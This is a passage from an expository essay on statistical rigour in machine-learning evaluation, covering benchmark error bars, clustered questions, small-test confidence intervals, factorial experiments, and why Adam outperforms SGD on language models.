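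One group of researchers tried to get around this by fine-tuning all the models on data relevant to the test before comparing them. König and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes the question from how training affects ability to how well a model adapts to the test. Published scores can also be biased because some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score.

Even a correct causal estimate may not apply to a particular developer's models. Few large models have complete public records, so researchers pool different model families to get a usable sample and estimate the average effect across them. If mathematics text helps models trained mostly on web pages but not those trained on code, the average may be wrong for both.

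### Many experiments inside one run

A single training run processes millions of documents, and some research questions are about the documents. To measure how much a model memorises, researchers can compare its loss on documents it trained on with its loss on held-out documents. Each document is then like a patient in a trial, and training on it is the treatment.

The documents in the two groups have to be comparable, and they may not be if, for example, the developer removed duplicates from only one group. Researchers can sometimes find groups that were split almost at random. A language model's vocabulary contains word fragments up to an arbitrary limit, so fragments just inside and just outside that limit should be similar. One team compared such fragments to measure how giving a fragment its own vocabulary entry changes the way a model handles it.

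The assumption of no interference is harder to satisfy. It requires that training on one document not affect the outcome for another, which rarely holds exactly because all the documents change the same weights. If training on a document lowers its own loss by 0.30 and the loss on similar held-out documents by 0.10, comparing the two gives an effect of only 0.20. König and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Randomly inserting artificial documents makes the groups comparable but doesn't prevent interference, and it also alters the training recipe. Accuracy fell by up to 5% in one such design, while the effect was negligible in another.

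These designs can't measure the effect of anything that all the documents share, such as the learning rate or the seed. König and colleagues consider statistical validity safe when a run contains many documents, but this makes the estimate precise only for that run, and another run might memorise more or less.

### Error bars for a finished model

Like the blood cell company, someone choosing between two finished models only needs to know how accurate those two are. Ordinary test-set statistics apply, though tests of language models often involve some complications.

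Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. As with datasets, this is an assumption, because test writers don't draw questions from a list. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so Miller splits each score into the model's average score on the question, x, and random variation around it with variance σ². If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its overall score is

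(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, Var(x) is 1/12 and the average of σ² is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one then reduces the variance of the mean score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. Sampling more answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

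Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier scores. In one of Miller's examples, every answer becomes predictable at temperature zero, so the model always correctly answers a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always fails one it used to get right 40% of the time. The variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as with one random answer per question, but averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

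When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question, as in the comparison of A and B on one test set. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

where ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' average scores. For a difference of 3 points, Miller calculates 969 questions, using ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the answers. But Miller's stated assumptions, evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5, give ω² = 1/12 and about 727 questions. If the answers are random, with σ² equal to 1/6 for each model, the test needs about 3,630 questions with one answer each, or about 1,020 with ten.

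### Questions that come in groups

Many tests include several questions about one passage of text or the same question translated into several languages. A model that misinterprets a passage can get several answers wrong, so the questions are not independent.

Suppose that two models take a reading test with 60 passages and ten questions on each. Exactly one model is right on 90 of the 600 questions. The first model is right on 57 of these and the second on 33, so the first leads by 24 questions, or 4 points. Treating the questions as independent gives a standard error of

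√((0.15 − 0.04²) / 600) ≈ 1.57 points

and a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 7.1 points, which suggests a real lead.

For grouped questions, Miller recommends a clustered standard error. Let d be the difference between the two models' scores on a question and d̄ its average over the test. The analyst adds up d − d̄ within each passage, squares each of the 60 sums, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by 600. If a passage consistently favours one model, its deviations add up and the standard error grows. If the differences within a passage have a correlation of 0.2, then by the formula for correlated results the variance is about 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The standard error rises to 2.63 points and the interval becomes −1.2 to 9.2 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

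The researchers could make the result more precise by writing 600 more questions. Adding ten to each existing passage would reduce the standard error only to 2.44 points, while writing them for 60 new passages would reduce it to 1.86.

Miller found that the effect of grouping varied widely across real tests of Anthropic's models. Of two reading tests, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one on DROP but only 10% larger on RACE-H. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was almost twice as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

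*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school mathematics problems by changing details in a template. Each test had 100 problems, but the number of templates they came from varied between tests.

| Templates × variants of each | Standard deviation of the score, in points | How often an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score |
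|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

The ordinary intervals had almost the same width in every row, although the true uncertainty more than tripled. Correcting for the groups is unreliable when there are few of them. With ten templates, the intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from other problems and using it to widen the ordinary intervals.

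Researchers can also estimate the correlation from other models' results. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu used the public results of ten earlier systems to predict how much grouping would increase the uncertainty for 119 others. The prediction was within 3% for a typical system when the tasks came from at least two projects, but individual systems varied considerably. Grouping mattered less on this benchmark, where 40 tasks from two projects provided about as much information as 26 randomly chosen ones.

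### Tests with few questions

Most of these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many current tests are too small for this approximation to be reliable. Tests of advanced abilities need experts to write and check the questions, so they often have only tens or hundreds of them.

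The failure is most obvious when a model answers every question correctly. The estimated standard error of its accuracy is then √(1 × 0 / n) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even if the test had only 20 questions. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because resampling 20 correct answers always gives 20 correct answers. For those 20 questions, the Wilson interval, which includes every accuracy reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval is almost the same if every accuracy is considered equally plausible before the test.

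The standard method also fails in less extreme cases. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. For a single model, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For grouped questions on small tests, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. A Bayesian method also did best when comparing two models on the same questions.

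These simulations give the Bayesian methods an advantage, because the simulated accuracies followed the distributions that the methods assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones. In the simpler cases, the Wilson interval did equally well, so a Bayesian approach isn't required.

### Results at several levels

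An evaluation often has more than one level of grouping, with repeated answers to each question, questions within tests, and tests within fields such as coding and reasoning. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, developed hierarchical models for such data at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. A simple version is

correct answers in field j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

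log(p_j / (1 − p_j)) = θ_j

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, σ)

As in the hierarchical model for several datasets, each field's estimate moves towards a common average, which helps most when a field has few questions. This is useful for tests of AI agents, where running one task can cost hundreds of dollars.

Luettgau and colleagues applied the hierarchical model to results from an older language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. The average over all questions is 78%, because most of them were about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the scores in the two fields. The two figures estimate different things, although Luettgau and colleagues present the second as a correction of the first. The 78% describes performance on a mixture of questions like the one in the data, while the second figure gives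 the fields equal weight.

Two fields are also too few to estimate how much fields vary. The prior for σ put only about 5% probability on values above 0.2, although the two fields differ by about 1.8 on the model's scale. Any claim about a third field would depend heavily on that prior.

Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. When there is too little data, this rule can lead to a false conclusion of equivalence. A model with 700 correct answers out of 1,000 has an interval of about 67% to 73%, and one with seven out of ten has an interval of about 39% to 89%. The two would count as equivalent, although the second model's true accuracy could easily be 50%. Using a zone of practical equivalence, as in the comparisons over several datasets, avoids this mistake.

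### Prompts and test setups

The score also depends on how the researchers word the prompt, how many attempts and how much reasoning they allow, and which scaffold they use. The scaffold is the software that gives an agent its tools and passes information to it. Luettgau and colleagues list prompts and scaffolds among the sources of variation that a statistical model can include, but researchers can't estimate how much the prompt affects the score from a test that uses only one.

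If a score has a standard error of 0.4 points from the choice of questions, and reasonable prompts change it with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total standard error for a claim about reasonable prompts in general is √(0.4² + 2²) = 2.04 points. Adding questions would barely reduce it. Averaging the score over five randomly chosen prompts would reduce it to about 0.98 points.

Repeating questions can also reveal unreliability that an average score doesn't show. Suppose a model gets 97% of the questions on an easy test right on a single try. If it had a 97% chance of answering any question correctly, independently on each try, and was asked each question five times, it would on average get 86% of the questions right on all five tries. If it always failed on the same 3% of questions and got the rest right, that share would be 97%. A single try can't distinguish these cases, but the difference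 matters to someone who needs a model to work every time.

A scaffold can also suit one model better than another. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test with a scaffold that its developer adapted to it, but 70% with the standard scaffold. The first score measures what the model can do with software that suits it, and the second measures what it does with software that every model shares. The 20-point gap does not measure random variation, because the developer did not pick the scaffold at random.

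If a rival model scores 80% with the standard scaffold, it is ahead of the first model when both use that scaffold. Comparing the rival's 80% with the first model's 90% would repeat the mistake of tuning A more than B, because only the first model had a scaffold adapted to it. A fair comparison of the two models at their best would require adapting a scaffold to the rival too.

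## Which experiments show when a result will hold?

Even a fair comparison of two models or methods usually shows only which is better on average over the tests. Someone whose data differ from the test data needs to know under which conditions each is better, which requires a different kind of experiment.

### Races and controlled experiments

Hooker (1995) argued in *Testing Heuristics* that researchers who study search algorithms were racing them against each other when they should have been doing experiments. Competing programs differ in many ways at once, so a race rarely shows why the winner won. Hooker compared this to basing structural engineering on contests between complete bridges. The test problems are also biased, because they usually first appear in a paper on an algorithm that solves them well. Later algorithms with different strengths then look weak on them.

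Hooker's alternative is to change one thing and predict the effect. He and a colleague did this with a type of program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. The program picks a variable, tries "true" and then "false", and simplifies the remaining formulas each time. They changed only the rule for picking the next variable. They had two explanations for why some rules work better: good rules might choose the branch most likely to contain a solution, or they might simplify the formulas most. They used each explanation to predict which rules would do best. The results refuted the first explanation and were consistent with the second. The program was slower than the best published ones, but the result gives researchers a reason to expect certain untried rules to work.

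One argument for races is that users need fast, accurate programs, not explanations. Hooker partly agrees, and considers benchmarks suitable for developing products but not for research. The argument is stronger than this concession suggests, because a plain test program leaves out components that might cancel the effect being studied. If a commercial program already simplifies its formulas in another way, a better rule may add nothing, and only a test of the complete program would show that. However, a race helps only users whose problems resemble the ones in the race.

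### Varying several factors together

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen factors. The team with methods A and B could carry one out in four steps:

1. Choose four factors with two levels each: the method (A or B), the staining of the photographs (even or uneven), the tuning budget (5 or 40 trials for each method) and the codebase (the team's own or an independent one).
2. Train and test in all 16 combinations, several times each, with new training data and seeds.
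3. Subtract B's accuracy from A's in each of the eight combinations of staining, tuning and code.
4. Average the eight leads, then check how they change with each factor and each pair of factors.

Averaged over tuning and code, the accuracies might be:

| Method | Even staining | Uneven staining |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| B | 92.5 | 80.0 |
| A's lead | −0.5 | +6.0 |

Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Here A's lead changes by 6.5 points with the staining. The lead averages 2.75 points over the two columns, which is not close to its value for either kind of photograph. If a fifth of the photographs have uneven staining, A's overall lead is the 0.8 points seen earlier. A is ahead on both averages even though B is more accurate on evenly stained photographs.

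Changing one factor at a time can miss an interaction. Suppose that on unevenly stained photographs, A leads B by 10 points after 5 tuning trials but by only 2 after 40, because B needs more tuning to handle uneven staining. On evenly stained photographs, A trails by 0.5 points with either budget. A team that starts with even staining and 5 trials, then changes only the staining, sees A take a 10-point lead. If it instead changes only the tuning, it sees no effect. It would then wrongly expect A to lead by 10 points after changing both, when the lead would be 2.

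Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, advise researchers to measure main effects first and interactions later. This saves computing, because the difference between two leads has twice the standard error of their average, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many runs. But when an interaction is large enough to change which method wins, as in the table, the main effect alone is misleading.

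A factorial experiment supports a claim about how A's lead depends on the tested factors, within the tested levels. As Hooker points out, it can also include the tuning settings as a factor, so researchers can measure their effect on the comparison instead of arguing about whether the tuning was fair. The main limit is the number of combinations, which reaches 729 with six factors at three levels each.

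### Changing one property of the data

Real datasets rarely differ in only one respect, so researchers often have to make datasets that do. The team could take 2,000 evenly stained photographs and digitally alter a copy of each to make the stain uneven. The cells and labels stay the same, so any change in A's lead comes from the alteration.

Eugster, Leisch and Strobl (2010; journal version 2014), in *(Psycho-)Analysis of Benchmark Experiments*, built two artificial datasets, each with 400 examples, two input variables and two classes. The datasets matched on every property the researchers measured, except that a straight line could separate the classes in only one of them. Linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight boundary, did very well on that dataset and badly on the other. Two more flexible methods did well on both.

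An experiment of this kind supports the causal claim that changing this property is enough to change the result, at least in data like these. It does not show how often the property matters in practice. The alteration may also introduce unintended features, such as sharp digital edges that cause errors in B but never occur in real stain. The team could check for this by having a laboratory stain some samples twice, once evenly and once unevenly.

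Generating test problems at random is no substitute for deliberately controlling their characteristics. Hooker describes research on random sets of logical formulas, which tend to be hardest at a certain ratio of formulas to variables. Nearly all random sets with that ratio are hard, which makes the ratio seem to be all that matters, but practical problems with the same ratio vary greatly in difficulty, apparently because some of their structures almost never arise by chance.

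### Relating wins to features of the data

Researchers with results on many existing datasets can look for features that predict which method wins. Eugster and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Draw many samples from each dataset, train every method on each sample and test it on the examples left out.
2. Describe each sample by features such as its size, the number of classes and the skewness of its variables.
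3. Record a win, loss or tie for every pair of methods on each sample.
4. Give each method k a strength π_k, chosen to fit these outcomes.
5. Test whether the strengths change with any feature. If they do, split the samples at the value where the change is clearest, and repeat within each part.

The model behind step 4 is

P(k beats j) = π_k / (π_k + π_j + ν√(π_k π_j))

where ν controls how common ties are. Without ties, a method of strength 0.6 beats one of strength 0.2 three times out of four. The result is a tree with a separate ranking of the methods at the end of each branch. In the artificial example, the tree correctly split on a measure of how well a straight line separates the classes (p < 0.001).

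That p-value relied on 200 samples from only two datasets. This didn't mislead the researchers, because they had built the datasets and knew the answer. A few real datasets would differ by chance in many features, and repeated sampling could make any of these features look significant.

*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 algorithms, with up to 30 hyperparameter settings each, on 176 datasets. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. They did better relative to neural networks on large datasets and on irregular ones, such as those with skewed variables. On about a third of the datasets, light tuning of one boosted-tree method helped more than choosing between boosted trees and neural networks.

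The individual relationships were weak. The correlation between dataset size (on a log scale) and the error of XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, had a reported 95% interval of −0.27 to −0.18. An interval that narrow would need about 1,760 independent observations, so the calculation seems to have counted the ten test folds of each dataset separately. With one observation for each of the 176 datasets, the interval would be about −0.36 to −0.08. The study also drew on a library of 965 features. If each were tested separately at the 5% level and none mattered, about 48 would pass by chance.

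To guard against this, McElfresh and colleagues predicted performance on each dataset using the other 175, and reported that the features were predictive. This is a good check, but it is too easy when datasets share a source. Two of the datasets, mfeat-fourier and mfeat-zernike, describe the same 2,000 handwritten digits in different ways. Leaving out all the datasets from one source together would be a stricter test.

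With a model of this kind, a user can predict results on new datasets from a similar collection before training anything. The model does not show that a feature causes the win, because large datasets, for example, may differ from small ones in other ways. Altering the data can help test for a cause. McElfresh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding uninformative variables made the neural network ResNet less accurate, and they found the same trend for ResNet across their own datasets.

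### Why does Adam beat gradient descent on language?

The optimizer Adam usually trains language models much better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does, while the two often perform similarly on photographs. Researchers have proposed several explanations that predict different results in new cases.

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) traces the gap between Adam and SGD to rare words. A language model learns to predict the next word, so each word is a class. Most words are rare, but rare words together make up much of any text. Kunstner and colleagues sorted the words by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on all ten groups.

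A simplified version of their argument treats each word as a separate problem. If a word has frequency π and the learning rate is α, gradient descent multiplies the error on that word by 1 − απ at each step. Suppose the most common word makes up 5% of the text. A learning rate of 20 removes its error in one step, and much larger rates make training unstable. At a rate of 20, the factor for a word with a frequency of 0.005% is 0.999, so 90% of its error remains after 100 steps. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which roughly cancels π.

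To test whether rare classes cause the gap, Kunstner and colleagues added them to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with ten classes of thousands of images each. They created about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and adding a different barcode to the corner for each class. Both optimizers fitted the original dataset. On the altered one, where rare classes made up half of the data, Adam made progress on that half but gradient descent made almost none. A gap also appeared with photographs from ImageNet when the class frequencies imitated those of words, and even with a linear model on random inputs. If this explanation is right, Adam should do better than gradient descent wherever rare classes make up much of the data, in text or other data.

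Adam's advantage over SGD with momentum seems to depend on batch size. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) tuned both optimizers and trained a language model on 1.3 billion tokens with batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences. SGD matched Adam at the smallest size and fell behind as the batches grew. The mix of rare and common words was about the same in small and large batches, so rare words alone could not explain the difference.

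With a fixed amount of text, larger batches also mean fewer steps. Srećković and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with the number of steps fixed, and found that SGD could catch up with Adam if it trained for long enough. Their explanation is that Adam behaves much like a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient, and noise often makes the sign wrong in a small batch. If a gradient is a hundredth of the noise in one example, the average progress per step is about four times as large with a batch of 1,024 as with 64. SGD's average progress per step at a given learning rate is the same for both batch sizes, but with a fixed amount of text it takes only a sixteenth as many steps with the larger batch.

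In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), Marek, Lotfi and colleagues tested batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and found that even SGD without momentum was competitive at the smallest sizes. They also found that Adam's performance with small batches depended on tuning. Some earlier researchers had concluded that Adam does badly with small batches, but they had used the same setting at every batch size for how quickly the influence of past gradients fades. When Marek and colleagues repeated one of those experiments with a slower fade, small batches became competitive.

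These results are compatible with the experiments on rare classes, several of which used the entire dataset as one batch, because rare classes may slow SGD mainly when batches are large. Kunstner and colleagues said they did not measure how the effect of rare classes depends on batch size.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, varied the data, the network design and the batch size, and retuned Adam and SGD each time. Adam still did better than SGD on human DNA, which they represented with only five symbols, four of them about equally common, so rare classes aren't necessary for a gap. Rare classes aren't sufficient either, because the gap shrank by about 93% when they repeated an ImageNet experiment with many rare classes but used a more modern network and limited the size of gradients. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't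 show which one mattered. In another experiment on a larger set of photographs, SGD's final loss was 13% lower than Adam's with one network, but 12% higher after three changes to the network's design.

| Explanation | What the experiments varied | Where Adam should lead | Results that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare classes (Kunstner and colleagues) | Class frequencies in text, images and random data | Wherever rare classes make up much of the data | SGD level with Adam on text with small batches |
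| Batch size (Srećković and colleagues; Marek and colleagues) | Batch size and tuning, on text | With large batches but not small ones | Adam ahead on DNA with a batch of 1; SGD ahead on photographs with a batch of 65,536 |
| Data, network and batch size together (Zhang and colleagues) | All three, plus tuning | Above a batch size that differs for each combination of data and network | None among their own experiments |

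The combined explanation fits best partly because it rules out the fewest outcomes. Under its mathematical model, Adam can lead at every batch size, SGD can lead at every batch size, or the lead can pass from SGD to Adam as batches grow. The model rules out only a lead that passes from Adam to SGD as batches grow. Predicting which case applies to a new dataset would require estimating the noise and the curvature of the loss beforehand. Most developers of large language models don't need that prediction, since they use large batches to train efficiently, and Adam has led on text at those batch sizes.

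### The extrapolator's circle

An explanation helps with a new case only if the new case works in the same way. Suppose toxicologists want to know whether a substance that causes cancer in rats also does so in humans. The rats are good evidence only if the two species are similar in the relevant respects. But to establish that, they seem to need to know how the substance acts in humans, which would make the rats unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

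Steel replies that researchers can compare part of the process without knowing all of it. They first work out each step of the mechanism in rats, then compare the species only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. If every route to the outcome passes through one late step, comparing that step may be enough, because earlier differences would show up there. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats much more readily than in mice. Toxicologists can compare how rat, mouse and human livers process the poison without causing cancer in people.

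The reply works only if the researchers know which steps matter, and they can be mistaken. In the Adam case, someone who believed the rare-class explanation would have compared class frequencies in the old and new ImageNet experiments, found them similar, and wrongly predicted a large gap. Critics also point out that the closer a step is to the outcome, the closer measuring it comes to measuring the outcome itself.

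In machine learning the circle is often easy to avoid, because a hospital with labelled photographs can test A and B on them. Steel's reply matters when labels are expensive, training is too expensive to repeat or the new data don't exist yet. If A does better because it handles uneven staining, the hospital can measure the staining in unlabelled photographs and check whether digitally altering the stain changes A's predictions. It can do both without knowing which method is more accurate on its photographs.

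### Writing down the limits of a finding

Many papers end with a warning that the results may not generalise to other datasets, but this is true of every experiment, so it doesn't help readers decide where to rely on the result. Kunstner and colleagues were more specific. They wrote that rare classes were probably not the only cause of Adam's advantage, that they had studied training performance and not accuracy on new data, and that they had left the interaction with batch noise for future work. A reader in 2024 could therefore tell that small batches were a case to check, a year before experiments showed that Adam's advantage can vanish with small batches.

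A useful statement of limits gives the conditions that the researchers varied, those they held fixed, the point at which the result should reverse, and an observation that would show the explanation to be wrong. Suppose the team completes its factorial experiment, obtains the accuracies in the table above, and finds that tuning and code make little difference. B's advantage on even photographs is 0.5 points, with an interval from 0 to 1. As before, the two methods then break even when about 8% of photographs have uneven staining. If B's advantage is really 1 point, that share rises to 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%. The team could then write:

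> A was 6 points more accurate than B on photographs with uneven staining and about 0.5 points less accurate on the rest. This held with 5 and 40 tuning trials per method and in two codebases. All training sets had about 8,000 photographs, and the uneven staining was created digitally. A should be more accurate overall where more than 14% of photographs have uneven staining. Below that share, B may be more accurate. We did not test other types of microscope or smaller training sets. If A is not more accurate than B in a laboratory where at least 30% of photographs have uneven staining, our explanation is probably wrong.

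A laboratory manager can apply this without labelling any cells, by checking 100 randomly chosen photographs for uneven staining. If 20 have it, the 95% interval for the true share is about 13% to 29%, and A is probably the better choice. If only two have it, the interval is about 1% to 7%, and the manager has little reason to replace B.
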